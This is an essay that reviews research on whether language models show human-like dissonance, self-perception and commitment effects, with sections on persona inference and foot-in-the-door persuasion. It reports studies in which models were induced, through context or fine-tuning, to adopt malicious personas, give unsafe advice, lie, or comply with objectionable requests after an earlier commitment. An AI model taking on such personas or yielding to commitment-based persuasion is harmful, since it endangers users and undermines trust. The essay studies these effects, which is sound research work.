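The critics also argue that choice affects a model's output only through its context, as everything else does, and that small, arbitrary changes in wording or format can alter the output dramatically. Different responses to two prompts can therefore be explained without assuming that the model has a self. This is correct, but arbitrary sensitivity predicts only that ratings will differ, not in which direction. In Study 2, choice strengthened the effect of both essays, as dissonance theory predicts. If the wording had pushed each effect in a random direction, this would still have happened one time in four, which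 is too often to rule out chance.

Researchers could write fifty versions of the order and fifty of the offer, including polite orders and brusque offers, so that having a choice no longer coincided with polite wording. An effect that held across all of them would be hard to attribute to particular phrasing.

In their published reply, Lehr and colleagues rejected the charge of anthropomorphism, noting that they had described mimicry and explicitly denied that their results indicate sentience. They also offered new data that they said "invalidate" the critics' evidentiary claim, which concerned authorship. Even if a model's own essay moved its ratings more than a supplied one, this would show that authorship matters, but it would not establish the other steps in the inference from choice to selfhood.

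### A human effect or a textbook effect

Lehr and colleagues compared GPT-4o with human evidence that looked stronger then than it does now. They regarded the effect of choice as strikingly human and the large shift under orders as less so, because people who have no choice supposedly change little. The 2024 replication suggests the opposite, since its students changed about equally whether or not they were reminded that they were free to choose. GPT-4o therefore resembled those students most in shifting under orders and differed from them in responding to choice.

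If a model shows an effect that thousands of people did not, it might have learned the effect from psychology textbooks, though this is only a hypothesis. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) points out that models train on detailed descriptions of classic psychology experiments, including the expected results. Its example is Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which participants judge the lengths of lines after hearing other people all give the same wrong answer. A model that goes along with the group may be conforming, or it may have recognised the experiment and reproduced the expected result.

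The Putin prompts closely follow a standard dissonance procedure, so recognition is plausible there too, but no one has shown that it happened. Lehr told Dolan that he had expected carry-over but no choice effect, and that the team almost left choice out of its early pilots. His surprise makes it less likely that the researchers nudged the result, but it has little bearing on recognition, because a model could have learned the textbook prediction whatever they expected.

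Researchers could test directly whether the choice effect comes from the psychology literature or from how people ordinarily write about their choices. They could take an open model, which anyone can retrain, and train a copy on a few invented psychology chapters reporting that people change their minds more after acting under orders than after acting by choice. They would then run the essay experiment on both versions. The effect should weaken or reverse in the retrained copy if it comes from the literature, and change little if it comes from ordinary writing.

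Training a model from scratch without any account of dissonance research would be an even cleaner test, but it would be expensive, and the idea is hard to exclude because it has spread far beyond psychology books. It would be cheaper to disguise the procedure, for example by hiding the choice inside a routine office task about an invented politician. If the disguise shrank the effect most in the models best at naming the original experiment, recognizing the experiment would be its more likely cause.

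### Simulated people with a theory built in

Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, built theories of attitude change into simulated people and checked whether the classic results followed, rather than testing whether a model shows dissonance by itself. Google's Gemma 2 model played each participant, who had a personality and invented childhood memories, while a "game master" program ran the simulated laboratory.

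Before each action, a participant built on Festinger's theory goes through a fixed series of prompts. The model summarises the situation, lists three of the character's attitudes and three beliefs, and looks for contradictions among them. If it finds an important one, it notes that the character feels discomfort, proposes three ways to resolve it, picks the most plausible and adds that to the character's memory as a thought. In one example, a character named Priya has agreed to describe a tedious task as enjoyable for $5, and she comes to think that $5 is a reasonable amount for a quick favour.

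The version built on Aronson's theory reacts only to contradictions that threaten the character's view of themselves as moral or competent. The version built on Bem's theory determines what kind of person the character is, what kind of situation they are in and what such a person would do in it. A "Minimal" version leaves these steps out.

Matyas and colleagues simulated three experiments, with 50 runs per condition. In one, simulated participants rated household items, chose between items and then rated them again. Another updated Festinger and Carlsmith's peg-turning study, with payments of $5 and $200. In the third, participants learned they would have to eat a dead earthworm, waited ten minutes and were then told they could measure it instead.

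| Result | Original study | Festinger | Aronson | Bem | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in chosen item's rating, hard choice | 0.86 | 1.18 | 1.55 | 1.45 | 0.20 |
| Rise in chosen item's rating, easy choice | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.29 | −0.50 | 0.02 |
| Enjoyment of dull task, small payment | 1.35 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.15 |
| Enjoyment of dull task, large payment | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0.39 | −0.02 | 1.33 |
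| Enjoyment of dull task, control | −0.45 | 0.22 | −0.81 | −0.46 | 0.40 |
| Ate the worm despite the late alternative | 80% | 60% | 78% | 86% | 0% |

All three theory-driven versions reproduced the main patterns, but the fit was worse for a second question from the peg-turning study, about willingness to take part in another such experiment. On that question, the Aronson participants reversed the original order and were least willing after the small payment.

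In the peg-turning task, Minimal participants who had agreed to call the task enjoyable rated it at 1.15 or 1.33, compared with 0.40 for those who had only agreed to talk about it. These differences are four to five times their standard error, which suggests that attitudes did change, although Matyas and colleagues state that the Minimal version showed no attitude change in any condition. Dissonance theory predicts a higher rating from participants paid the smaller sum, but the plain model did not show this effect. Like GPT-4o under orders, and like the students, it moved toward the position it had taken whether or not it had a good outside reason for taking it.

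Matyas and colleagues did a great deal of manual tuning before the theory-driven participants produced the known results. Early participants treated turning the pegs as a mindfulness exercise, so the researchers inserted a memory of finding the task "tedious and somewhat boring". Others helped the experimenter out of kindness, which made the payment irrelevant, so the researchers repeatedly stressed how small or generous the sum was. Participants asked to rate products distrusted the manufacturers, and some in the worm experiment raised concerns about animal welfare or research ethics. One remedy was to give participants a memory of having no ethical concerns and finding the experimenter trustworthy.

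Matyas and colleagues present this tuning as a finding because it exposes assumptions about 1950s participants that the original theories left unstated. It does this well, but a simulation tuned until it matches a result is not an independent prediction of that result. One prompt in the Festinger version even includes the claim that people typically rationalise completed actions rather than reverse them, which is close to the conclusion under test. Matyas and colleagues claim only that their mechanisms are sufficient to produce the patterns.

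The lack of a payment effect in plain Gemma 2 doesn't contradict the choice effect in GPT-4o, because the experiments differ in almost every respect. Lehr and colleagues had GPT-4o write a 600-word argument and then answer as itself. The Minimal version used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and described a character in the third person. Its commitment was a line in the character's memory saying that they had agreed to the favour. Matyas and colleagues varied payment and never compared an ordered essay with a chosen one. To find out whether the models differ, someone would have to give Gemma 2 the Putin prompts used with GPT-4o.

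The simulations show one way a model could produce a dissonance-like pattern without feeling anything. In the Festinger version, the discomfort and the thought that relieves it are both sentences in the context, and later ratings depend on that thought as they would on any earlier text. A model that reasons in writing before it answers could happen to write out the same steps. Matyas and colleagues had to prompt for every step, so their work gives no reason to think that models do this on their own.

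### A change of attitude or a change of words

A model's rating of Putin may not match what it internally represents as true, because a model can output a statement that it represents as false. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* by having models play historical figures. Charles Darwin, for instance, would have accepted that light travels through a substance called the aether. They examined whether a model playing Darwin only asserts this or also comes to represent it as true.

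The researchers mainly used a truth probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity. They trained it on 800 true and 800 false statements and scaled its output so that false statements average 0 and true ones 1. They also tested how firmly a model held a claim by putting the claim in the model's own turn and replying, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Their main model was Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

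When instructed to play the character, the model gave the character's identity in every check, but little changed internally. False claims that the character would have believed scored only slightly less false than comparable claims the character would have rejected.

Training the model on 300 examples of the character's speech raised the score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, and the model defended them 14 per cent of the time. A more thorough form of character training raised the score by 0.12, and the model defended the beliefs 62 per cent of the time. Training on bad medical advice, which can make a model broadly malicious, produced the largest increase, raising the score of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. After this training, the model defended 56 per cent of the false claims in a wider set.

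Like an instruction to play Darwin, writing an essay about Putin changes a model's context but not its training. The natural guess is that GPT-4o's ratings shifted with little change in how the network represents Putin. This remains a guess because Sturgeon and colleagues tested neither GPT-4o nor persuasive essays, and GPT-4o was answering as itself, not as a named character. Their probe was also trained on factual statements, whereas "Putin is a good leader" is an evaluation. They caution that even for factual claims, the probe may partly track how plausible or coherent a statement is.

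To settle the question, researchers would need to run the Putin experiment on an open model, with a probe trained on evaluations that the model reliably accepts or rejects. They could read the probe before and after the model writes the essay, with and without a choice, and also when the user supplies the essay. They should also ask for judgements that depend on the opinion, such as a forecast of how one of Putin's policies will turn out. If having a choice changed the ratings but not the probe readings or the forecasts, it would have changed only the model's stated opinion.

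Standing by the rating when challenged would not by itself show that a model's attitude had changed. The model with thorough character training defended its false claims about as often as the one trained on bad medical advice, although its probe score had moved less than half as far. Within the first kind of persona training, on 300 examples, probe scores and defence rates did agree to some extent. The model defended about 7 per cent of claims with probe scores one standard deviation below the average, and 27 per cent of those one standard deviation above.

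## Self-perception and why a model might stay in character

The social psychologist Daryl Bem explained the dissonance experiments without appealing to discomfort. In articles published in 1967 and 1972, he argued that people infer their own attitudes partly the way they infer other people's, from what the person did and the circumstances. A woman asked whether her husband likes brown bread may say that he must, since he is always eating it. Bem thought the husband himself might answer in much the same way.

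People infer their attitudes from their own behavior mainly when inner cues, such as feelings or memories, are weak or ambiguous. Later experiments supported this. Participants learned to associate one signal with telling the truth and another with lying. The signals then affected their recall of a task only when their memory of it was weak.

On this theory, a man in Festinger and Carlsmith's study who hears himself praise a dull task draws the same conclusion a stranger would. He infers that he probably meant it if he was paid $1, but not if he was paid $20, because the money explains the praise. Choice matters for the same reason, since an essay that someone had to write reveals little about their opinion.

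Bem reasoned that if participants know little more than an observer does, observers should be able to predict the results. He had students listen to an account of a man who did the peg-turning task and then told a woman that it was fun. The students thought the man had enjoyed the task more if they heard that he was paid $1 than if they heard that he was paid $20. Dissonance reduction could hardly explain their judgments, because they had never done the task themselves.

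Critics replied that the students, unlike the real participants, didn't know how bored the participants had been beforehand. When other researchers told observers the person's earlier opinion, the observers' judgments no longer matched the dissonance results. Bem and a colleague answered that participants whose attitudes had shifted tended to remember their old attitude as the same as the new one. Even so, observers who predict a result correctly show only that inference could produce it, and the participants may have reached it some other way.

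By the mid-1970s, some psychologists doubted that any experiment could separate the two theories, since supporters of each could adapt their theory to explain results that seemed to favor the other. Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977), in *Dissonance and self-perception*, proposed that self-perception applies when people argue for a position they already find acceptable, even if it isn't quite their own, and that dissonance applies when they argue for a position they reject.

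The experiment gave some participants an outside stimulus to blame for any unease. If unease drives attitude change, people who blame the stimulus should not change their attitudes. When they could blame the stimulus, participants who had freely endorsed a position they rejected changed no more than a low-choice group. Participants who had endorsed an acceptable position still changed more than the low-choice group, as expected if their change did not involve unease.

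Other researchers questioned the division, and Fazio and colleagues defended it in *On the relationship of data to theory* (1979), arguing that neither theory could explain all the results alone. But their evidence depends on the choice effect, which did not appear in the 2024 replication. Most students in that replication strongly opposed higher fees, so its null result applies mainly to the cases that Fazio and colleagues explained by dissonance. It did little to test the cases they explained by Bem's self-perception theory.

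### Working out who is speaking

Self-perception requires only the ability to infer from an act and its circumstances what sort of person would do it. Learning to predict text gives a model practice at this. If a character in a story has made three cruel remarks, predicting the next one well depends on recognizing that the character is cruel.

Bem's comparison with an outside observer also fits a model almost literally. A model has no separate memory of writing a text, so if someone else puts exactly the same text in the same place, the network computes the same internal values as if it had produced the text itself.

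The prediction can be written as a sum over possible characters:

P(next words | text) = Σ P(next words | character) × P(character | text)

The last factor is the inference, and Bayes' rule gives its value. Suppose a speaker is either considerate or ruthless, and the model starts with a 1 per cent probability that the speaker is ruthless, or odds of 1 to 99. The speaker answers a series of questions, such as whether they would lie to get a promotion. A ruthless speaker says yes 80 per cent of the time and a considerate one 20 per cent. Each yes is four times as likely from a ruthless speaker, so it multiplies the odds that the speaker is ruthless by 4.

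| Yes answers so far | Odds of ruthless to considerate | Probability of ruthless | Probability that the next answer is yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 99 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 4 : 99 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 16 : 99 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 64 : 99 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 256 : 99 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 1024 : 99 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 4096 : 99 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

The first two answers change little, the next two change a lot, and later ones change little again. The speaker seems to settle into a character and stick to it, although the calculation includes no reward for consistency.

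The circumstances matter because they change how much each answer reveals about the speaker's character. If someone orders the speaker to say yes, a ruthless speaker might do so 95 per cent of the time and a considerate one 76 per cent. Each yes then multiplies the odds that the speaker is ruthless by only 1.25, and four of them raise the probability from 1 per cent to 2.4 per cent, rather than to 72 per cent. This difference is a choice effect like GPT-4o's.

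Real models produce curves of this shape. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) filled the context of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, with up to 128 answers to questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?" The answers matched a persona that the model rarely adopts by default, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one. The matching answer was "no" for half the statements, so the model could not succeed by repeating the more common answer. As the number of answers in the context grew, the probability that the model would answer in line with the persona rose slowly, then steeply, then levelled off.

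Bigelow and colleagues fitted an equation in which the log of the final odds equals the log of the starting odds plus the evidence from the answers. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's measured probabilities on data not used for fitting. The equation differs from the worked example only in that later answers count for less than earlier ones. If the discount were a square root, for example, 16 answers would count as much as 4 undiscounted ones.

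The equation also covers *activation steering*, in which researchers add a chosen pattern to the network's internal activity. Steering toward a persona shifted the whole curve, as if the starting odds had changed. In the example above, multiplying the starting odds by 4 would have the same effect as one answer.

The close fit is less impressive than it sounds, because Bigelow and colleagues tested it on held-out steering strengths, not on new personas. And a Bayesian equation can describe a network's behaviour well even if nothing in the network functions as a list of characters with probabilities attached.

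The change also spreads to other topics, which is a stronger sign that something like a character is involved. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (*In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, 2026) gave models harmless first-person facts from Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a birthplace in Austria near the German border. After about six facts, Llama 3.3 70B began to identify as Hitler. Across 38 questions on unrelated subjects, including ethics and daily life, its score for how well its answers matched good values fell from about 91 to 74 out of 100.

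The method failed with old-fashioned bird names, German cities and Israeli dishes, even after 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the examples must point to a character already familiar from the training text. If carry-over from context explained the effect, a list of birds should work as well as a famous person's biography.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues apply the same idea to training as well as context. In their persona selection model, a language model can already simulate many characters, and assistant training refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict how training on a reply will change the Assistant, they ask what sort of character would give that reply, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character.

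This helps explain some odd results. Training a model to write insecure code can lead it to express a wish to harm people, and training it to use archaic bird names can lead it to say that the United States has 38 states. A programmer who secretly adds vulnerabilities is more likely than most to be malicious, and someone who uses those bird names probably lives in the nineteenth century. When the user asks for insecure code in the training examples, the broader change doesn't appear, because writing it on request isn't a sign of malice. Bem's argument about circumstances applies here too, with training examples in place of a person's own acts.

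In a more direct case, *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) trained ten open models only on the immediate reactions that would follow from a core belief, such as being incapable or worthless. The belief showed up in unrelated tasks. Models trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable said "I don't know" to factual questions within their knowledge three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief. The researchers had predicted this effect before testing it.

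Marks and colleagues also cite behaviour that probably no one trained on purpose. Claude has explained a craving for sugar by referring to "our ancestors", and a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. A human character would naturally say such things. Researchers also found that training on insecure code strengthens an internal pattern that is active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters.

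The account has trouble with inconsistent characters. In one example, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirms in its reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8, then answers that this is incorrect, then apologises and reverses itself. Marks and colleagues' best guess is that the model is trying to combine two conflicting ideas of the Assistant, one knowledgeable and one inclined to answer no to simple arithmetic questions. This may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because almost anything a model writes could then be explained as either a character or a failed attempt at one.

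They are unsure how fully the Assistant character explains an AI assistant's behavior. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the characters and has no aims of its own. At the other, which they call the shoggoth view after a fictional monster, the network has alien goals and only plays the Assistant. An intermediate possibility is a "router", a simple mechanism that picks a character for each situation.

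The router, which chooses the character that answers, matters most for consistency. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to have Alice lie, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switched, each answer would be in character, but the system as a whole would contradict itself.

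One of their experiments also counts against the simplest operating-system view, because the Assistant's preferences affected text the model wrote as the user. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between a dice problem (heads) and a request for help poisoning a city's water (tails). Claude continued the user's sentence with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 variations, the trained model generally favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer, while the version from before assistant training was typically close to even.

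A model also doesn't always stay in the character it starts with. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) identified a direction in the internal activity of three open models that tracks how close each model is to its default Assistant character. Coding and how-to questions kept the models near that default, but conversations with emotionally distressed users or about the model's own nature tended to move them away from it, which sometimes led to harmful replies.

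A model can also drift the other way, from an assigned character back toward the ordinary Assistant. In an example from *Persistent Personas* (2025), Google's Gemma 3 27B kept its assigned persona through a long conversation about that persona, but lost it during an equally long one about completing a task. Both patterns would make sense if the model infers who is speaking from the conversation so far, because pages of ordinary task work are evidence that the speaker is the ordinary Assistant.

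### A character carried by yes and no

Feng and Radmard (2025) found in *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* that models can pick up a persona from yes-or-no answers to nonsense questions, which reveal much less about who is speaking than biographical facts do.

In the study described by Radmard (2025), researchers prompted a model to act as either a safe adviser or one who gives dangerous advice in a single field, such as medicine, finance or sport. After the model answered some real questions in that role, they asked it nonsense questions like "Would teaspoons whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami?" and recorded how strongly it leaned toward yes or no. On some of these questions, the model's leaning distinguished the two advisers well.

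The researchers then opened a new conversation without the persona prompt or the earlier advice. They filled it with the most revealing nonsense questions, each followed by the answer more typical of one of the advisers. They then compared the probabilities the model assigned to a set of safe answers and a set of unsafe answers to real safety questions.

The control conversation contained the same questions in the same order with random answers, so the effect could not come from the questions themselves. In most cases, answers taken from the dangerous adviser made the model lean toward unsafe advice. In Mistral Small 24B this held for every field, and answers collected in one field also affected the others. Llama 3.1 8B was less consistent. Only answers collected after medical advice reliably shifted its advice in every field, and its financial advice hardly changed.

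Radmard reports the direction of these effects but not their size, and used a method designed to amplify them. The researchers picked the questions that best separated the personas and measured small changes in probability rather than whether the model wrote something dangerous. The study therefore shows that the answers can influence a model, but not that a few stray answers would noticeably change its advice.

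Even with this control, if the dangerous adviser tended to answer "no" more often than the safe one, the model could have responded to the number of noes rather than to particular answers. Shuffling each adviser's answers among the questions would test this, because it would keep the number of noes the same.

One result doesn't fit a simple tendency toward self-consistency. When the researchers removed the persona prompt before asking the nonsense questions but left the dangerous advice in place, Mistral's answers had the opposite effect in the new conversation. Radmard suggests that the model had become defensive after finding the unexplained advice. If so, the answers faithfully carried its current character, which differed from the one its earlier words displayed. The abstract of *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* refers to "a drive for self-consistency", but inference about the speaker,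 which involves no drive, explains this result more easily.

### Three routes to consistency

A model could become consistent by imitating people who stick to what they have said, by inferring who is speaking, or through later training that rewards coherent answers.

Imitation and inference are easy to confuse because both come from human text. Suppose half the writers on a forum recommend dogs as pets 90 per cent of the time and the other half only 10 per cent, and that no writer is influenced by their own earlier posts. After one recommendation of a dog, the chance that the same writer's next recommendation is also a dog is

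0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

compared with 0.5 for a writer chosen at random. A model that learned from this forum would produce consistent characters, even though no one on it felt bound by anything. The same logic lies behind Chen and Risen's criticism of the rating experiments, where a choice reveals a preference that was already there. Imitation in the stronger sense requires the writers to have changed after committing themselves, for example by defending a recommendation because they had made it.

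The routes lead to different expectations:

| Route | Before assistant training | After assistant training | If someone else supplies the words | In a fresh context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of committed writers | Present for any speaker | Present unless training removes it | Binds the speaker whose turn contains the words | The position disappears with the text |
| Inference about the speaker | Present, and spreads to unrelated topics | Present, but overturning the Assistant takes more evidence | Weaker if the words belong to another speaker or followed an order | Disappears unless old answers or notes carry the evidence |
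| Reward for coherent answers | Weak or absent | Strongest in the Assistant's turns | Follows the Assistant's marker | The habit remains but the particular position does not |

The inference explanation has the best evidence so far. It predicts the observed spread from biography to ethics, and from nonsense to safety advice. Commitment alone does not, because a writer committed only to having been born in Austria has no reason to change their view of anything else.

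Comparisons of models before and after assistant training have mostly looked at internal representations. Lu and colleagues mapped how Gemma 2 27B represents hundreds of characters and found nearly the same main dimensions in the version without assistant training. They gave that version text written by the trained one, so the result shows how it represents characters while reading, not while playing them. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that internal directions for character traits extracted early in the first stage of training still steered the finished model. Both results suggest that a model can represent characters long before assistant training.

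Assistant training also has an effect, as the coin-flip experiment shows. But neither that experiment nor the studies of internal directions compared how much an earlier answer makes a model keep its position before and after assistant training. This comparison would be the clearest test of whether rewarding coherence matters, and it would take little compute with open models.

Tests that change who supplied the text give mixed evidence. GPT-4o's ratings of Putin followed the essay even when the user had supplied it, which fits plain carry-over at least as well as any of these routes. But when a reader tried to repeat the Hitler experiment with all the questions and answers in the user's turn, Llama 3.3 70B commented on the person they seemed to describe instead of adopting that persona. Inference about the speaker predicts this, though the reader gave only two examples, and Berczi and colleagues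 reported similar replies in their own work.

The nonsense questions test the prediction about fresh contexts. A persona carries over to a new conversation if its old answers are included, and random answers in the same places don't have the same effect. Training can also carry a persona over without any text in the context. Berczi and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the biographical facts and then gave it contrary evidence in context, such as the reply that an AI has no physical form and so wears no glasses. This evidence reversed 68 per cent of the damage to the model's values score after two rounds of training, but only 14 per cent after five.

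Nobody has cleanly separated imitation from inference. One way would be to give a model so many of a character's answers that another would reveal almost nothing new about the character, then have the character take a position on a minor new question. If the model is only inferring what the character is like, that position should hardly affect its later answers to other questions. If the model defended the position against good evidence, as a committed person might, that would point to imitation.

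### A character to continue

In Bem's theory, a person comes to believe something about themselves. A model instead uses its inference to predict the next word, and the character it identifies need not be itself in any sense, just as an actor can work out from the script that Iago is spiteful without learning anything about their own temperament. Berczi and colleagues say that personas induced through context are largely role-play, in which the model infers that the user wants it to adopt a character.

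A model's claims about itself can depend closely on the role it is playing. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B write one-sentence news summaries as 22 different characters and then asked it whether it had written them. As the ordinary Assistant, it gave a probability of about 0.85 to having written the Assistant's summaries, 0.89 for the librarian's, and only 0.05 for the pirate's, although the same network had written them all. When told to be a pirate, it claimed the dragon's summaries as its own at a rate of 0.97.

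These judgements track how well the text suits a character, which helps a model continue that character, but they are poor evidence that it remembers writing the text. Self-descriptions have a related weakness. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of twelve models from six developers, found them largely generic. A person who inferred their attitudes from their own behaviour should produce a description that fits them better than it fits others.

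The comparison with Bem fits better on his condition that inner cues are weak. A model's closest equivalent to a strong cue is a character that training has made very probable, and the GPT-4.1 results show that the context could change the model's character less after more training. But any system that weighs evidence against a starting probability will behave like this, so the resemblance is too general to show that models and people share a more specific process.

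Extreme statements might distinguish self-perception from inference about who is speaking. Fazio and colleagues limited self-perception to positions that a person already finds acceptable. A system that infers who is speaking should shift most after a statement far outside the Assistant's normal range, because a statement the Assistant would almost never make is especially informative about the speaker. Researchers could have a model voice a series of freely chosen positions, from ones it often takes to ones it never takes, and measure how far its later answers shift.

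Bem had not specified how people draw inferences about themselves from their behaviour, so Matyas and colleagues supplied the self-directed step by borrowing a procedure that starts with the question "What kind of person am I?" A model that is only predicting text needs only to infer what kind of person is speaking. To test whether that inference is limited to the speaker, an experimenter could induce a persona through the Assistant's replies and then have the model write the user's next message, as in the coin-flip test. If the persona appeared there too, the inference would have spread beyond the character whose behaviour prompted it, although this could still be leakage between roles rather than a belief about the model itself.

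## Keeping to small agreements and failing investments

If people infer what they are like from their actions, doing a small favour could make them more willing to do a larger one, because they may conclude that they are helpful. The psychologist Robert Cialdini included this idea in a broader account of persuasion in his 1984 book *Influence*. According to his commitment-and-consistency principle, people who have taken a position or agreed to something feel pressure to act in line with it. The pressure comes partly from their own wish to be consistent and partly from other people, who tend to see inconsistency as a sign of weakness or dishonesty. Cialdini argued that commitments are most effective when they are active, public, effortful and freely made.

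Escalation of commitment is a more harmful form of the same tendency, in which people put more into a failing course of action because they have already invested in it. Both could affect language-model agents, which agree to tasks, write plans and then have to decide whether to continue.

### Small requests and large ones

*Compliance without pressure* (Freedman and Fraser, 1966) reports the experiments that made the foot-in-the-door technique famous. In the first, a caller telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked a few questions about the soap they used. Three days later he asked whether five or six men could come to their homes for two hours to list every household product the women owned. Of the women who had answered the questions, 52.8 per cent agreed, compared with 22.2 per cent of women who received only the large request.

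Another group of women agreed to answer the questions, but the caller never asked any, and 33.3 per cent later accepted the large request. A further group only heard a description of the caller's organisation, and 27.8 per cent accepted. Doing the favour therefore seems to have mattered more than agreeing to it, although with 36 women per group the gap between 33.3 and 52.8 per cent could be due to chance.

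In the second experiment, a visitor asked people either to display a small sign or to sign a petition, about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. About two weeks later, a different visitor asked them to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn. Among people who had no earlier visit, 16.7 per cent agreed. Agreement was 76.0 per cent among those first asked to display a small sign about driving, and between 47 and 48 per cent in each of the other three groups. Since the second visitor was a stranger, friendliness toward the first one can't explain the result. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who say yes may start to see themselves as the sort of person who supports good causes, an idea close to the theory that Bem applied to dissonance a year later.

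The usual effect is much smaller. The correlation between receiving the small request and agreeing to the large one was about 0.32 in the first experiment and 0.59 for the small driving sign in the second, but later meta-analyses put the average at roughly 0.1 to 0.2. If half of all participants agree, a correlation of 0.15 means 57.5 per cent agree after a small request and 42.5 per cent agree without one. Arthur Beaman and colleagues reported in 1983 that nearly half of the studies they pooled showed no effect or an effect in the opposite direction.

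Psychologists also disagree about the cause. A small request may change how people see themselves, suggest that helping is normal, or make them feel obliged to the person who asked. Jerry Burger concluded in a 1999 review that several processes operate at once, some of which work against the technique. For example, people may resent a second request that comes too soon, or feel they have already done their share.

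The best evidence for a wish to be consistent comes from differences between people. In 1995 Cialdini, Melanie Trost and Jason Newsom published a questionnaire measuring preference for consistency, with items such as how important it is to someone that their actions match their beliefs. In their experiments, only high scorers showed the foot-in-the-door effect. A sense of what is normal would not obviously produce that difference. But if only some people have the preference, "humans keep to their commitments" is too simple a standard for judging a model.

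### Commitment or precedent in a model

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, including Cialdini, found that an earlier commitment raised agreement to a later objectionable request from 47 to 83 per cent across three reasoning models. They think the most plausible explanation is that models learn from human text in which people follow through on commitments, and that later training rewards the models for being cooperative.

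That may be right, but a model could produce the same result by following precedent. A judge can follow an earlier ruling without having made it or feeling attached to it. Similarly, an earlier agreement leaves a yes from the assistant in the context, and carry-over makes another yes more likely. So does inference about what kind of character is speaking. The model might also infer something about the user, or about which requests are acceptable in this setting. Comparing conversations with and without the earlier commitment can't separate these effects from any added effect of a wish to be consistent.

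Researchers could draw on Cialdini's four conditions to look for commitment bias in language-model agents. The requests could be harmless, such as tidying a short table and later a very long one.

Delia Cioffi and Randy Garner tested the effect of active commitment by asking students to volunteer for an AIDS education project. Some volunteered by filling in a form, and others by leaving blank a form for people who did not want to take part. Similar proportions agreed, but 49 per cent of the active volunteers turned up, compared with 17 per cent of the passive ones. In a model, a comparable difference could arise just because active agreement adds words to the context. A fair test would use the same sentence in both conditions, such as "the assistant will do the tables", and vary only whether the assistant or the user writes it. Even then, a model, unlike a person, can be affected only by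 the record of a promise and not by having made it, because an identical sentence inserted by an experimenter would have the same effect.

A public commitment puts a person's reputation at risk. In a 1955 experiment by Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard, some students wrote down and signed their judgements of line lengths, while others wrote them privately and then erased them. Those who had signed were more likely to stand by their judgements when others disagreed. Many models now write out reasoning that the user doesn't see, so an experimenter could put the same commitment in either the hidden reasoning or the visible reply. If simple carry-over explains the model's consistency, the placement should make no difference as long as both stay in the context. A model that had learned people's concern for reputation should stick more firmly to a commitment in the visible reply. The experimenter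 would also need to try a neutral sentence in both places as a control, because training may teach a model to treat everything in its hidden reasoning as more provisional.

*Effort* is harder to apply to language models. Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills reported in 1959 that women who took an embarrassing test to join a discussion group rated a dull discussion more highly than women who had joined easily. A model generates an embarrassing word with about the same computation as any other word. Hard work mainly adds text to the model's context, and this text could strengthen carry-over even if effort itself has no effect. To isolate effort, an experimenter would therefore need to keep the text fixed and change only a note that the work had taken 3 steps or 300.

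Jonathan Freedman's experiment with a toy robot is a well-known example of the *freely made* condition. He told boys not to play with the robot, threatening some with severe consequences and giving others only a mild warning. About six weeks later, when the threat no longer applied, 77 per cent of the severely threatened boys played with it, compared with 33 per cent of the mildly warned boys. Cialdini's explanation is that the mildly warned boys took responsibility for their decision. But the experiment was small, and the choice effect did not appear in the 2024 replication. GPT-4o did show a choice effect, but inference about the speaker could produce it without any sense of obligation.

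Releasing the model from its promise might be a better test than any of these. After the assistant agrees to do the tables, the user could say that the agreement no longer applies, and then make the larger request. This would end the commitment but leave the precedent in the context. In a control conversation, the user would instead make an irrelevant remark of the same length. If the release made no difference, precedent would be the better explanation. If it removed most of the effect, the model would at least be treating a promise differently from an example, as people do.

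### Staw's failing division

Staw (1976), in *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, studied what happens when an earlier decision turns out badly. Business students played a financial executive at a company with falling profits. Those in the high-responsibility groups chose which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, would receive $10 million for research and development. They then saw figures for the next five years. Half saw that their chosen division had done badly and the other had recovered, and half saw the reverse. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Students in the low-responsibility groups made only this last decision, after reading that someone else had made the first.

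In *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993), the 119 students who had made the first choice themselves put an average of 64.8 per cent of the money (about $13.0 million) into their original division if it had done badly, and 46.0 per cent (about $9.2 million) if it had done well. Staw found that students who were personally responsible for a bad result reinvested more than any other group.

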